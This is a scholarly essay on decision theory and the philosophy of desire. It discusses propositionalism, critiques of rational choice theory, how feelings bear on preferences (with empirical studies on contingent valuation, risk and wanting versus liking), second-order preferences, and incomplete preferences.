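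Hurley's own challenge is more modest. He accepts that desires rationalize actions and that every desire can be expressed with a that-clause, but he denies that the state of affairs described by the clause must be what the person desires. He relies on Talbot Brewer's distinction between strong and weak propositionalism. Strong propositionalism holds that the real object of a desire is always a proposition, so that to desire something is to aim at making a proposition true. Weak propositionalism holds only that each desire has a matching proposition whose truth is necessary and sufficient for getting what one desires. Hurley needs only the claim that its truth is necessary. If Nora wants to keep her promise and does so, the proposition "Nora keeps her promise" will be true, but the object of her desire was keeping the promise, not that proposition.

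Another of Hurley's examples shows why a proposition's truth may not be sufficient. Suppose a man wants to tell Smith the truth out of respect for her. If he tells her only after someone has exploited her, and in a way that makes her uncomfortable, then "he tells Smith the truth" is true, but he has not done what he wanted to do. Hurley argues that lengthening the proposition to "he tells Smith the truth out of respect for her" does not help, because the man can make it true only by telling her the truth out of respect, which takes the original desire to do so. The longer proposition describes what will have happened if he succeeds, which Hurley calls the "constitutive consequence" of his action, rather than his aim.

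This does not refute a strong propositionalist who uses "object" to mean whatever must be true for a desire to be satisfied. With the longer proposition, she and Hurley agree about when the man gets what he wants but disagree about whether we can tell from this what he wants. Hurley takes a better argument from Moran. If wanting to go to a party is wanting that one go, it is the same kind of desire as wanting that a friend go. But a person can simply go herself, while she can only cause her friend to go, perhaps by giving him reasons. Someone who treated her own actions as events to arrange would be strangely detached from them. A propositionalist could accept this and attribute the difference to how the desires work, since only a desire about oneself can lead directly to one's own movements. She could also borrow Lewis's view that to want something is to want to have a property, which fits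 "to go to the party" better than a that-clause does.

Philosophers often defend strong propositionalism by saying that beliefs and desires have the same objects but opposite "directions of fit." Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while desires are supposed to make the world fit them. The idea goes back to Anscombe's example of a man with a shopping list and a detective who records what he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his own list, the mistake is in what he did, but if they don't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the record. Hurley points out that the man's list expresses an intention *to buy* things, whereas the detective's expresses a belief *that* he bought them. The example therefore gives no reason to think that both attitudes are directed at states of affairs.

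### The charge against rational choice theory

Rational choice theory is the version of expected utility theory that economists and political scientists use. Anderson (2001) argues in *Unstrapping the straitjacket of ‘preference’* that the concept of preference does "triple duty" in economics, as the basis for theories of behaviour, welfare and rationality. Drawing on her work, Hurley argues that rational choice theory contains all three commitments of the Standard Story: preferences rationalize choices, their objects are states of affairs, and the rational act is the one that brings about the available outcome the agent most prefers.

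Hurley's book develops the charge with Anderson's example of voting. Suppose the chance that one vote decides an election is one in ten million, and a voter would pay $10,000 for her candidate to win. Her vote is then worth a tenth of a cent to her, so the slightest inconvenience is a reason to stay at home. Hurley reports that Anderson thinks the same reasoning applies to a voter who cares about everybody, because voting always inconveniences someone. That is less clear, because if the victory were worth $10 to each of 50 million people, the same chance would make the vote worth $50 in all.

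But even if the sums favour voting, they may not give people's reason for doing it. Anderson suggests that citizens who identify with a group accept that any reason for one member is a reason for all. Hurley thinks we overlook reasons like this, and the duty to vote that many citizens recognize, if we ask only what one ballot will change.

The charge is justified against theorists who use preferences to explain why people have reason to act. It is less justified against the theory's mathematics, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's prizes can be anything, and an economist who takes preferences to be patterns of choice does not claim that they rationalize anything. Hurley says only that preferences often have this rationalizing role, and he acknowledges in a note that Wedgwood has argued that the formal theory can do without the focus on outcomes.

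### One promise against five

A defender of the theory can also say that actions are among the things people rank. Hurley attributes this reply to Douglas Portmore and James Dreier, among others, who use it to turn rival moral theories into forms of consequentialism. If a woman refuses to commit one murder to prevent two others, they can say that she ranks an outcome in which she murders below one in which two other people do. (Jeffrey's theory needs no special step here, since it already treats acts as propositions.)

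Suppose Ruth has promised to help her neighbour move house on Saturday. She learns that five friends will forget promises they have made for that day unless she spends it going round to remind them. She can't do both, and she helps her neighbour. On another Saturday, when she is free, five friends are again about to forget their promises. She goes round to remind them and reaches four.

If outcomes differ only in how many promises people break, Ruth's choices look inconsistent. On the first Saturday she chose five broken promises over one, and on the second she chose one over five. If both choices reflect strict preferences, no utility function fits them.

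The inconsistency disappears if the outcomes include who broke the promises. Let *m* be the number that Ruth breaks and *n* the number that others break, and let

u(m, n) = −10m − n.

| Option | Broken by Ruth | Broken by others | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Saturday: help the neighbour | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| First Saturday: remind the friends | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| Second Saturday: stay at home | 0 | 5 | −5 |
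| Second Saturday: remind the friends | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Ruth chose the option with the higher utility both times. The formula also covers risks. If she could remind all five friends first, with a 30 per cent chance of arriving too late to help her neighbour, the expected utility would be 0.3 × (−10) = −3. This is better than −5, so she should take the risk. If she ranks every gamble this way, her preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy independence and continuity. She also can't be exploited by a money pump, because she accepts only trades that raise her expected utility. Most people think it matters who breaks a promise, so this is not a redescription that could excuse any choice.

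The formula commits Ruth to breaking her promise if that would save eleven other promises. If she would refuse however many promises were at stake, the theorist can replace −n with −9n/(n + 1), which never falls as low as −9. Continuity is harder to satisfy. Ruth's preferences violate it if she would not accept even a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking her promise in order to save five others. So do the preferences of someone who would not risk death at any odds for $10.

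Another difficulty arises if Ruth would not break one promise today even to stop herself from breaking five tomorrow. The formula gives −10 for breaking one and −50 for breaking five, which implies that she should break one today. To avoid this, the theorist can count a promise she breaks today as −100 and one she breaks later as −10. Her preferences then satisfy the axioms on any given day but change from one day to the next. On Friday, she would pay for an arrangement that made her break one promise on Saturday to stop her from breaking five on Sunday. On Saturday, she would pay to cancel it. She would then be back where she started, but with less money, like the man with the tea and the wine.

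### What the numbers leave out

Hurley objects that such numbers leave out Ruth's reason for helping, even if they fit her choices. She helps because she gave her neighbour her word, and breaking it would show a lack of respect for him and damage her own integrity. She is not trying to keep down the number of promises she breaks, let alone the number she breaks today.

He argues that putting her reasons into the outcomes doesn't help. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, in which a gangster pays for his coffee but would kill the barista if that suited him better. If the outcome is just "he pays", it is the same for the gangster and an honest customer, but a Kantian thinks only the honest customer acts from duty. If the outcome is "he pays for the right reason", the ranking can agree with the Kantian. But the best outcome is then whatever results from acting for the reasons the Kantian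 had already picked out, so the ranking doesn't explain why those reasons are good.

In his 2026 *Utilitas* review, *Paul Hurley, Against the Tyranny of Outcomes*, David Cummiskey finds this a convincing answer to people who rewrite other moral theories as forms of consequentialism. He is less impressed by the rest of the case because he thinks Hurley assumes from the start that consequentialism is unacceptable, and begs the question when he says that it gives people the wrong kind of reasons. Cummiskey also observes that if the Standard Story really leads to consequentialism, philosophers who accept the story have an argument for becoming consequentialists.

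Cummiskey's most useful point for decision theory is that consequentialists since John Stuart Mill have distinguished what makes an action right from how a person should decide what to do. An action could be right because of its outcome even if the agent should think only about her promise when deciding. Similarly, a utility function can show that Ruth's choices are coherent without being what she thinks about or her reason for acting. Coherence arguments only need a utility function to play this limited role, and they can show that her choices must not form a cycle without explaining why she should keep her word.

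The difference between representing Ruth's preferences and knowing her reasons matters when someone uses the utilities to predict what she will do next. Suppose that on the first Saturday she could bully her neighbour into releasing her from her promise and then remind all five friends. Nobody would break a promise, so the formula gives this option a utility of 0, the highest possible. Ruth might well take it if she wanted only a clean record, but she won't if she keeps her promises out of respect for the people she makes them to. A theorist can add a penalty for bullying, but he won't know to add it before she faces such a choice unless he understands why she was helping her neighbour.

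## Feelings as a source of valuation

Ruth might say she won't bully her neighbour because the thought of it makes her ashamed. Many valuations seem to come from feelings like this, and there are three ways to fit them into decision theory. One is to count the feeling as part of the outcome, so that bullying the neighbour leads to no broken promises and a week of shame. Another is to treat the feeling as the cause of a preference. Ruth then prefers broken promises to bullying because bullying makes her ashamed, and this preference can violate the axioms like any other. The third is to deny that the feeling is a preference. If her neighbour cheerfully releases her from her promise, Ruth may still feel a pang when she spends Saturday elsewhere, but be no less willing to do so. On this view, the axioms don't apply to the pang because it isn't a preference.

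These verdicts need not compete, since different feelings may deserve different ones.

### Prices for birds

Economists who want to know what a clean lake or a rare species is worth to the public sometimes ask people how much they would pay to protect it. Supporters of this method, contingent valuation, think careful questions reveal genuine preferences. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that the answers mostly express attitudes. An attitude, in the definition they adopt, is a tendency to evaluate a particular thing with some degree of favour or disfavour. Its object can be anything people can like or dislike, such as a person, a species or an abstract idea. The core of an attitude is a good or bad feeling of some intensity, which the object evokes when someone considers it by itself.

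If prices express such feelings, they should rank things in much the same order as other expressions of feeling. In 1994 Kahneman and Ritov showed 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum headlines about public issues, such as the threat of pollution to the peregrine falcon, each with a proposed remedy. Some visitors said what they would pay for the remedy. Others rated their political support for it, the importance of the problem, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The 37 issues came out in a very similar order on all four measures, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87. But this is weak evidence against genuine preferences, because someone who prefers saving falcons to saving snails would presumably also call the falcons' problem more important.

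The better evidence concerns quantity. In a 1992 study by William Desvousges and colleagues, people read that migrating birds drown in uncovered oil ponds, which the birds mistake for water, and said what they would pay for nets to cover the ponds. The number of birds that the nets would save each year differed between groups:

| Birds saved each year | Average amount people would pay |
|---|---|
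| 2,000 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 |
| 200,000 | $88 |

According to Kahneman and colleagues, people probably imagine one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil. The price reflects their feeling about that bird, so the number of birds hardly affects it.

Other economists blamed the survey. Michael Hanemann objected in 1994 that it had also described the deaths as much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent, and about 2 per cent of the bird population. Someone who cared about the population as a whole might reasonably have thought all three losses small. This is a good objection to the bird study, but it does not explain similar results elsewhere. In a British survey, people would pay only 29 per cent more for a road safety programme that prevented three times as many injuries. Residents of four western American states would pay only 28 per cent more to protect all 57 of their wilderness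 areas than to protect one.

People do take quantity into account when it is prominent and easy to judge. Kahneman and Ritov asked people how much of a $40 contribution they would redirect to restoring a species in a nature preserve, and varied the species and how far its numbers had fallen. People were willing to redirect more for popular species and for larger declines. But a larger decline raised contributions by about the same amount whether or not the species was popular, even though one would expect the loss of half the dolphins to matter more to someone who cares more about dolphins.

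None of this strictly violates an axiom. A person can consistently value 2,000 birds at $80 and 200,000 at $88 if she hardly cares about any birds after the first 2,000. But if she would also pay $80 for each additional 2,000, someone could sell her the nets in a hundred instalments and collect $8,000 for what she would have valued at $88 as a single purchase. The economist Peter Diamond proposed a test that rules this out. Apart from the effect of having less money left, what she would pay for two things together should equal what she would pay for the first plus what she would pay for the second once she has the first.

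Stated prices fail related tests by large margins. In one study, people said they would pay $85 to protect the Alaskan coast from oil spills when they considered nothing else, but only 29 cents when they first named a sum for environmental protection in general and then divided it up. Even the order of two issues can depend on whether people compare them. In preliminary results from Kahneman and colleagues, people rated the importance of damage to coral reefs and of a rise in multiple myeloma, a cancer, among the elderly. They rated the reefs as more important when each issue came first (3.78 against 3.24), but the cancer as more important when each came second, after the other (4.26 against 3.62). Feelings about one thing at a time therefore may not provide the stable ranking that the axioms require.

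If people would actually pay these inconsistent sums, their feelings cause preferences that a coherence argument could criticize. But nobody collected the money, so the answers may be more like expressions of approval than offers to buy. Kahneman and colleagues allow that the standard theory might still hold for more consequential decisions, though they expect feelings to guide many of those too. The surveys therefore fit best with the view that these feelings are not preferences about numbers of birds. An economist would have to charge people for the nets to show that they are.

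### Kisses and side effects

Under the independence axiom, someone who prefers $50 to a kiss must also prefer a 1 per cent chance of $50 to a 1 per cent chance of the kiss. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, suggested that people depart from this pattern when one prize arouses much stronger feelings than the other. They asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When both prizes were certain, 35 per cent chose the kiss, but 70 per cent did when each prize had a 1 per cent chance. Different people faced the two versions, so the comparison assumes the groups were alike, and the difference amounts to only about seven people.

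In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 people. 51 per cent chose the kiss when it was certain and 47 per cent when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt. So the original result is no longer good evidence that strong feelings make people violate independence. Even if it had been replicated, one could have argued that a 1 per cent chance of the kiss includes the pleasure of daydreaming about it, which would make the feeling part of the outcome.

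Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, ran a more direct test by comparing the same people's choices. Forty students in Basel imagined being ill and said how much extra they would pay for a drug without a particular side effect. They did this for 12 side effects, from fatigue to memory loss. They then chose between drugs that might have side effects, and between lotteries in which each student's own prices replaced the side effects.

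Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid a fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. She chooses between a 15 per cent chance of fever and a 10 per cent chance of insomnia, and later between a 15 per cent chance of losing 20 francs and a 10 per cent chance of losing 25. The expected losses are 3 and 2.50 francs. If her prices are accurate, she is indifferent between the fever and losing 20 francs, and between the insomnia and losing 25. Independence then requires her to make the same choice in both versions. On average, the students switched in 46.4 per cent of the problems. They chose the option with the smaller expected loss 61 per cent of the time when the losses were money, but only 49.4 per cent of the time when they were side effects.

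Students who guessed would have switched about half the time, so these percentages alone do not show that feelings caused a systematic change. But Pachur and colleagues found that a simple rule often fitted the choices about side effects: compare the worst result of each option and take the less bad one, whatever the probabilities. In a further study, they recorded which information people looked at and found that people gave less attention to probabilities when the options involved side effects. Someone who always followed the worst-result rule and minded insomnia more than fever would violate continuity, because they would accept a certain fever to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of insomnia.

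A defender of the students could question the prices. The students said a side effect would upset them more than paying what they had offered to avoid it. For memory loss, they rated how upset they would be at 9.5 and 7.5 respectively, on average, on a ten-point scale. If the prices were too low to reflect how bad some side effects were, the two versions were not equivalent, and switching need not violate independence.

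But the prices do not explain why people would look less at the probabilities. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) had suggested an explanation in *Risk as Feelings*, which proposed that feelings at the moment of decision can influence risky choices directly, as well as through people's estimates of the consequences. A student's dread as she chooses a drug is different from the misery of lying awake, which belongs to the outcome in which she has insomnia. If the dread ends as soon as she has chosen, whichever drug she takes, counting it in every outcome does not make her choice any easier to justify. This experiment therefore gives some support to the verdict that a feeling can cause a preference that violates the axioms, although that support depends on how reliable the prices are.

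### A cue for salt

In economics, "utility" can mean the weight an outcome has in a decision or the pleasure and pain it brings. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) call these decision utility and experienced utility. The two can differ because people misremember their experiences. For example, people remember a painful episode as less unpleasant if a period of milder pain is added to the end, so they may choose to repeat the longer episode even though it contains more pain.

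The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has found that "wanting" can change without "liking", and this does not depend on mistaken memories. Liking is the pleasure a reward gives when it arrives, and wanting is how strongly the reward, or a cue for it, attracts an animal. Berridge measures liking from facial reactions, since rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. Rats that have lost almost all of their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, no longer seek food, but their faces still show a normal liking for sugar placed in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine run faster towards sugar without showing more pleasure when they taste it.

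Mike Robinson and Berridge published the salt experiment in 2013. They trained rats with two metal levers. When one appeared, a tube delivered sugar solution into the rat's mouth, and when the other appeared, the tube delivered a solution about as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and shrink from the salt lever. The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that made them short of sodium, which they had never been before. When the salt lever next appeared, with no solution following it, the rats went up to it at once and sniffed and nibbled it much as they did the sugar lever.

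The rats' only experience of the salt had been disgusting, so no memory of enjoying it could have made the lever attractive. This is evidence against the view that wanting is always a forecast of pleasure based on past pleasure. But it does not show that the rats wanted something they would have disliked, because rats that lack sodium do show pleasure when they taste strong salt. The rats also did not violate an axiom by changing their behaviour. Salt for an animal that needs it can be a different outcome from salt for one that does not, just as lemonade in hot weather can differ from lemonade in the cold.

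During training, the solution arrived whatever a rat did, so approaching the lever was never a way to get salt. The rats seem to have been attracted to the lever itself. If the attraction only draws a rat towards the lever, we have no reason to treat it as a ranking of outcomes, and the verdict that the feeling is not a preference seems right. If a rat would also give up food for salt, we would have evidence of a preference that could enter into trades.

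Whether a craving shows a fault in a person's preferences depends partly on what a preference is. Berridge thinks that in addiction, wanting can grow while liking does not. Suppose a smoker buys cigarettes whenever she passes a certain shop, though she no longer enjoys them and thinks she would be better off without them. If preferences are choices, she prefers buying the cigarettes to keeping her money. If preferences are evaluations based on everything she thinks relevant, she prefers to keep her money but fails to act on that preference. Somebody could take her money on either reading, but the first is the only one on which a coherence argument would have to show a fault in her preferences.

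### The price of disappointment

Allais's problem, which put the sure-thing principle under strain, is also the standard case for counting a feeling as part of the outcome. *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016) gives a version with larger prizes:

| | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| L2 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| L3 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| L4 | 89% | 11% | 0% |

Many people again prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4. Someone who takes L2 instead of L1 gives up a 10 per cent chance of getting $5 million rather than $1 million, and in return lowers her chance of getting nothing by one percentage point. Taking L4 instead of L3 involves the same exchange. People tend to find this exchange worthwhile when it removes the risk of getting nothing, but not when it lowers that risk from 90 to 89 per cent.

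Suppose getting nothing has utility 0, $1 million has utility 10, and $5 million has utility 11.5. The expected utility of L1 is then 0.89 × 10 + 0.10 × 11.5 = 10.05, which is more than the 10 for L2. L3 has an expected utility of 1.15 and L4 has 1.10, so a person should choose L1 over L2 and L3 over L4. But suppose she would be bitterly disappointed to end up with nothing after turning down a certain million, and that this lowers the utility of getting nothing in L1 from 0 to −10. The expected utility of L1 falls by 0.01 × 10 = 0.10, to 9.95, so she should choose L2. If she would not be disappointed to lose in L3 or L4, because she never expected to win, L3 is still better than L4. The common preferences for L2 over L1 and for L3 over L4 then both maximize expected utility.

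She can also feel some disappointment in the second pair. If getting nothing costs her *d* in L1 and *e* in L3 or L4, then

U(L1) − U(L2) = 0.05 − 0.01*d*, and U(L3) − U(L4) = 0.05 − 0.01*e*.

With these utilities, her preferences are consistent provided that *d* is more than 5 and *e* is less than 5.

Like any redescription, this solution needs a rule for when outcomes count as different, but it also implies something testable about the person's feelings. Suppose she will forget the choice before the draw and never learn that she took part, so she has no disappointment to fear. If she now prefers L1 to L2, disappointment explained her original choice, and counting it as part of the outcome was correct. If she still prefers L2 to L1 and L3 to L4, something else explains her preferences.

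A person may care about risk itself. *What is Risk Aversion?* argues that disliking risk is different from having a falling interest in more of the same good, and illustrates the difference with a story by Bengt Hansson. A professional gambler refuses to exchange his only copy of a favourite book for an even chance of three copies or none. He does not mind risk, but he has little use for a second or third copy. Another person might refuse the same exchange because she hates gambling. Standard expected utility theory describes both with a utility function that rises more slowly with each copy.

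To separate them, the paper extends Jeffrey's theory to propositions about chances, such as the proposition that one has a 1 per cent chance of getting nothing. A person can value the absence of this risk for its own sake, without expecting to feel anything if she loses. This accommodates the common preferences in Allais's problem without any claim about disappointment. It also gives propositions a larger role, because the person cares about how the chances are distributed, and an object such as a book or a million dollars can't represent that.

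### Wanting what will satisfy

If outcomes include feelings, a theorist might hope to use how satisfied a thing would make someone to calculate how much she should want it. Kusser and Spohn (1992) argue in *The Utility of Pleasure is a Pain for Decision Theory* that this calculation is often circular.

They start with the usual method. Suppose that a situation A, such as having a certain job, may lead to satisfaction, B. The value A gets from its effects is

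Uᵉ(A) = U(B)P(B given A) + U(not-B)P(not-B given A),

and its total utility U(A) is this sum plus whatever value A has in itself. The method works only if the probabilities are available before anyone knows U(A). But how satisfied people are often depends on how much they wanted what they got. When the Denver Broncos scored the first touchdown of the 1988 Super Bowl, one viewer exulted and another grew nervous, because they wanted different teams to win. A woman who was miserable when she became pregnant two years ago may be happy to be pregnant now because this time she wants a baby. In such cases one needs U(A) to find the probability of B, and the probability of B to find U(A).

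Desires also affect the outside world, but this doesn't create a circle. If Ann wants to stay dry, her desire helps keep her dry only by leading her to take an umbrella. Once the theorist knows whether she takes it, the strength of her desire makes no further difference to whether she gets wet. But a desire can affect satisfaction without leading to any action, because both are states of the same mind. Kusser and Spohn trace the point to the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, who argued that people could not pursue happiness unless they already wanted particular things.

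In these cases they replace the calculation with a condition of equilibrium. If *x* is how much the agent wants A in total, and Uⁱ(A) is the value A has in itself, then

x = Uⁱ(A) + U(B)P(B given A and U(A) = x) + U(not-B)P(not-B given A and U(A) = x).

Suppose Helen is deciding whether to become a nurse. She values the job only for the satisfaction it might bring. Being satisfied has utility 10, and being dissatisfied has utility 0. If she wants the job to degree 5 or more, she has an 80 per cent chance of being satisfied, and otherwise 20 per cent. The equation then has two solutions. If she wants the job to degree 8, her expected satisfaction is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and if she wants it to degree 2, her expected satisfaction is 0.2 × 10 = 2. If her present job is worth 5 to her, she should change jobs in the first case and stay in the second. For someone who enjoys only what she doesn't much want,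 the probabilities may be reversed, in which case the equation has no solution.

Kusser and Spohn argue that it would be self-defeating for Helen to estimate how much she is likely to want the job and average over the possibilities. The average would settle exactly how much she should want the job, and so remove the uncertainty it was based on. They also see no confusion in saying both that Helen enjoys nursing because she wants to do it and that she wants to do it because she enjoys it. On their account, the first "because" gives a cause of her enjoyment, and the second gives a reason for her desire. That reason supports a desire she has, but she could not have derived the desire from it.

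The circle does not show that Helen must violate the axioms. A representation theorem starts with her preferences, however she came by them, and wanting the job to degree 8 or to degree 2 is compatible with a complete and transitive ranking. But we cannot derive that ranking from the value of her feelings. This limits the claim that a feeling is part of the outcome. Helen's satisfaction can appear in a full description of what happens to her, but a theorist who knows only the probabilities and how much she values being satisfied cannot work out which job she should prefer.

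Helen could try choosing the solution with the higher expected satisfaction. Kusser and Spohn doubt that this would help her much, because people rarely know how satisfying an unfamiliar life would be if they wanted it more, and they cannot adopt a desire at will. They think the equation is more useful for learning. A person who keeps going to rock concerts after the thrill has faded may have perfectly coherent preferences, so that no series of trades would expose a fault. But if she goes only for the thrill, her desire is out of balance with what now satisfies her, and she has a reason to change it. She might start to want something else or learn to enjoy the concerts in a new way; the equation does not determine which.

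## Conflicting attitudes and gaps in preference

Expected utility theory requires complete preferences, and a person in conflict with herself can still have them. She may want two things she cannot have together, love and hate the same man, want to be rid of one of her wants (as when a concert-goer who no longer enjoys concerts wishes she could stop wanting to go to them), or hold values that do not combine into a ranking. Only the last kind of conflict always leaves a gap in her preferences.

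### Conflict without gaps

Dora has a ticket for a concert, and a friend invites her to dinner on the same evening. She wants to do both. Suppose dinner is worth 6 to her, the concert 5, both 11, and an evening at home 0. She prefers both to dinner, dinner to the concert, and the concert to staying at home. These preferences are complete and transitive, and since she can't do both, she should go to the dinner. She may be sorry to miss the concert, but only because she values it, and the 5 already includes that value.

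Irene loves her brother, who brought her up, and hates him for gambling away their mother's savings. She is ambivalent, because she has opposed attitudes to the same person at the same time. In 1980 the philosopher Patricia Greenspan argued that ambivalence can be rational. In her best-known example, someone is both glad and disappointed that a friendly rival has won a post they both wanted. Hili Razinsky explains that Greenspan's main strategy was to distinguish emotions from judgements. Gladness and disappointment about the rival's success can both be appropriate, even though it can't be both true and false that his success is good overall.

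Irene's mixed feelings about her brother need not leave a gap in her preferences. If he falls ill, she may be sure she wants him to recover, and if he asks for a loan, she may be just as sure she wants to refuse. Her feelings could also make her preferences unstable, so that she sends him a cheque in the morning and pays the bank to cancel it in the evening. Or she may be unable to say whether she would rather he came for Christmas or stayed away, even though she doesn't find the two equally good. In that case her ambivalence has caused a gap, but is still distinct from it.

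### Wanting not to want

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt argued that people, unlike most animals, care about which of their desires move them to act. Jeffrey brought such attitudes into decision theory in "Preference among Preferences" (1974). Let S be the proposition that a certain smoker smokes tonight. He prefers S to not-S, but he wishes he had the opposite preference. Jeffrey treated "S pref not-S" as a sentence that is true if the smoker has this preference and false if he doesn't. It can therefore stand on either side of another "pref":

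(not-S pref S) pref (S pref not-S).

This does not contradict the smoker's preference for smoking, because it ranks a different pair of propositions. Suppose that the smoker values the four possible combinations as follows:

| | He smokes tonight | He does not smoke tonight |
|---|---|---|
| He prefers smoking | 4 | 1 |
| He prefers not smoking | 0 | 10 |

A smoker assigns desirability 4 to smoking when he prefers to smoke, 0 to smoking when he prefers not to, 1 to not smoking when he prefers to smoke, and 10 to not smoking when he prefers not to. He thinks it 90 per cent likely that he will still prefer smoking in the evening. Whether he smokes depends on whether the corner shop is open, and the chance of that is 50 per cent whatever he prefers. Smoking then has desirability 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6, and not smoking has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, so he prefers to smoke. But preferring smoking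 has desirability 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, and preferring not to smoke has 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, so he would rather prefer not to smoke. All four propositions still fit into a single complete ranking.

The example works only because the smoker might not act on his preference. Suppose he were certain that he would either prefer smoking and smoke, or prefer not smoking and abstain. Then "he smokes" and "he prefers smoking" would be true in the same worlds among those he considers possible, so they would have the same desirability. He could not want to smoke and also want not to prefer smoking.

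Jeffrey's treatment needs propositions because the smoker ranks states of his own mind. Unlike a cigarette, the claim that he has a certain preference can be true or false. Ann also ranks states of her own mind if she prefers pears to apples but wishes she didn't. Her preference may be between the fruits themselves, but she wishes that she preferred apples or, in Lewis's terms, wishes to have the property of preferring them. She might also dislike her taste for pears, as one can dislike a person, but to prefer having a different taste, she must compare having one with having the other.

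An economist who takes preferences to be choices needs another reading of second-order preferences. *Preference over preferences* defines preferring a preference as preferring to behave as if one had it. Somebody who prefers *x* to *y*, and prefers having this preference, then values the act of willingly giving up *y* for *x*. This makes second-order preferences easier to observe, but it leaves out part of what the smoker wants, since he would not get his wish if he behaved like a non-smoker all evening but craved a cigarette throughout.

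Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a desire about a desire is just one more desire, with no special authority over the others. The table partly supports him. It shows that the smoker can coherently have both preferences, but it doesn't show which of them he should try to change.

### Two careers and a pay rise

Gustafsson's *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) discusses someone who compares a career as a clarinettist with a career in law. She may reasonably not want to judge that either is at least as good as the other. Suppose that Nadia faces this choice, and that she cares about artistic fulfilment and financial security. She gives each career a score out of ten on both:

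| | Fulfilment | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Clarinet | 9 | 3 |
| Law | 4 | 8 |
| Clarinet after a pay rise | 9 | 3.5 |

If fulfilment has weight *w* and security has weight 1 − *w*, the clarinet is worth 9*w* + 3(1 − *w*), and law is worth 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*). Both are worth 6 if *w* is 0.5. But Nadia finds every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 reasonable and has no view about which is correct. Law is ahead by 6.4 to 5.4 if *w* is 0.4, and the clarinet is ahead by 6.6 to 5.6 if *w* is 0.6. If she prefers one career to another only when it is better on every weight she finds reasonable, she has no preference between the two.

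Suppose the orchestra offers her a little more money. The better-paid clarinet career is better than the original on every weight, but at a weight of 0.4 it is worth only 5.7, still less than law. The rise therefore doesn't settle her choice. If she had been indifferent between the two careers, any improvement to one would have settled it. To put the clarinet ahead on every weight she finds reasonable, the rise would have to lift its security score above about 4.67.

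This difference answers a common defence of completeness, reported by Blume and colleagues, that "people, in the end, make choices." Nadia will choose a career, perhaps by tossing a coin. But an indifferent person would choose the clarinet if she were offered a few dollars more for it, whereas Nadia would still toss the coin.

Philosophers disagree about how to describe Nadia's situation. Isaac Levi thought people often have to act before they have resolved a conflict between their values, and that they may then choose any option that is best on at least one of the weightings they have not ruled out. Ruth Chang holds that the two careers are on a par, which she takes to be a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. On another view, which Gustafsson discusses, Nadia's preferences are indeterminate rather than incomplete. One of the three familiar relations may then hold between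 the careers, but which one is unsettled.

Chang's argument for parity can be adapted to Nadia's case with a long series of careers in law, each slightly worse than the one before, ending with a miserable job in a failing firm. The clarinet is clearly better than the miserable job, so the two are comparable. Chang thinks that a slight difference in quality cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, the clarinet is comparable with every career in the series, including the good one at the start, even though it is neither better nor worse than that career, nor equally good. The weak point is that many slight differences can add up to a large one. One could argue similarly that a man with a full head of hair is bald. Someone who trades with Nadia need not settle this, because a small improvement does not decide her choice whether the careers are on a par or incomparable.

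### Sets of utility functions

Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, in a passage that *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes. He showed that an agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy the other axioms, in a suitable form, still has a utility function that gives a higher expected utility to any lottery she prefers. But a lottery with higher expected utility need not be one she prefers, because the function also assigns expected utilities to lotteries she has not ranked against each other. Someone who knew only the function could not tell whether she prefers one lottery to another or has not ranked them.

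In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok removed this defect by using a set of utility functions. Suppose that an agent's weak preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence and a form of continuity. There is then a set 𝒰 of functions such that she weakly prefers lottery *p* to lottery *q* if and only if

Σ *p*(*x*)*u*(*x*) ≥ Σ *q*(*x*)*u*(*x*) for every *u* in 𝒰.

She strictly prefers *p* if at least one function also ranks it strictly higher. When some functions rank one lottery higher and others rank the other higher, she has a gap in her preferences. Nadia's set contains one function for each weight from 0.4 to 0.6. If it contained only one function, her preferences would be complete, and the theorem would reduce to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) proved a related result for agents whose probabilities, like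 their values, may be unsettled.

Replacing the preference relation with "is not preferred to", the relation Savage worked with, removes the gap in the career example but violates another axiom, transitivity. The new relation is complete because nobody strictly prefers each of two careers to the other. But the better-paid clarinet career is not preferred to law, and law is not preferred to the original clarinet career. Transitivity would then require that the better-paid clarinet career not be preferred to the original, but it is.

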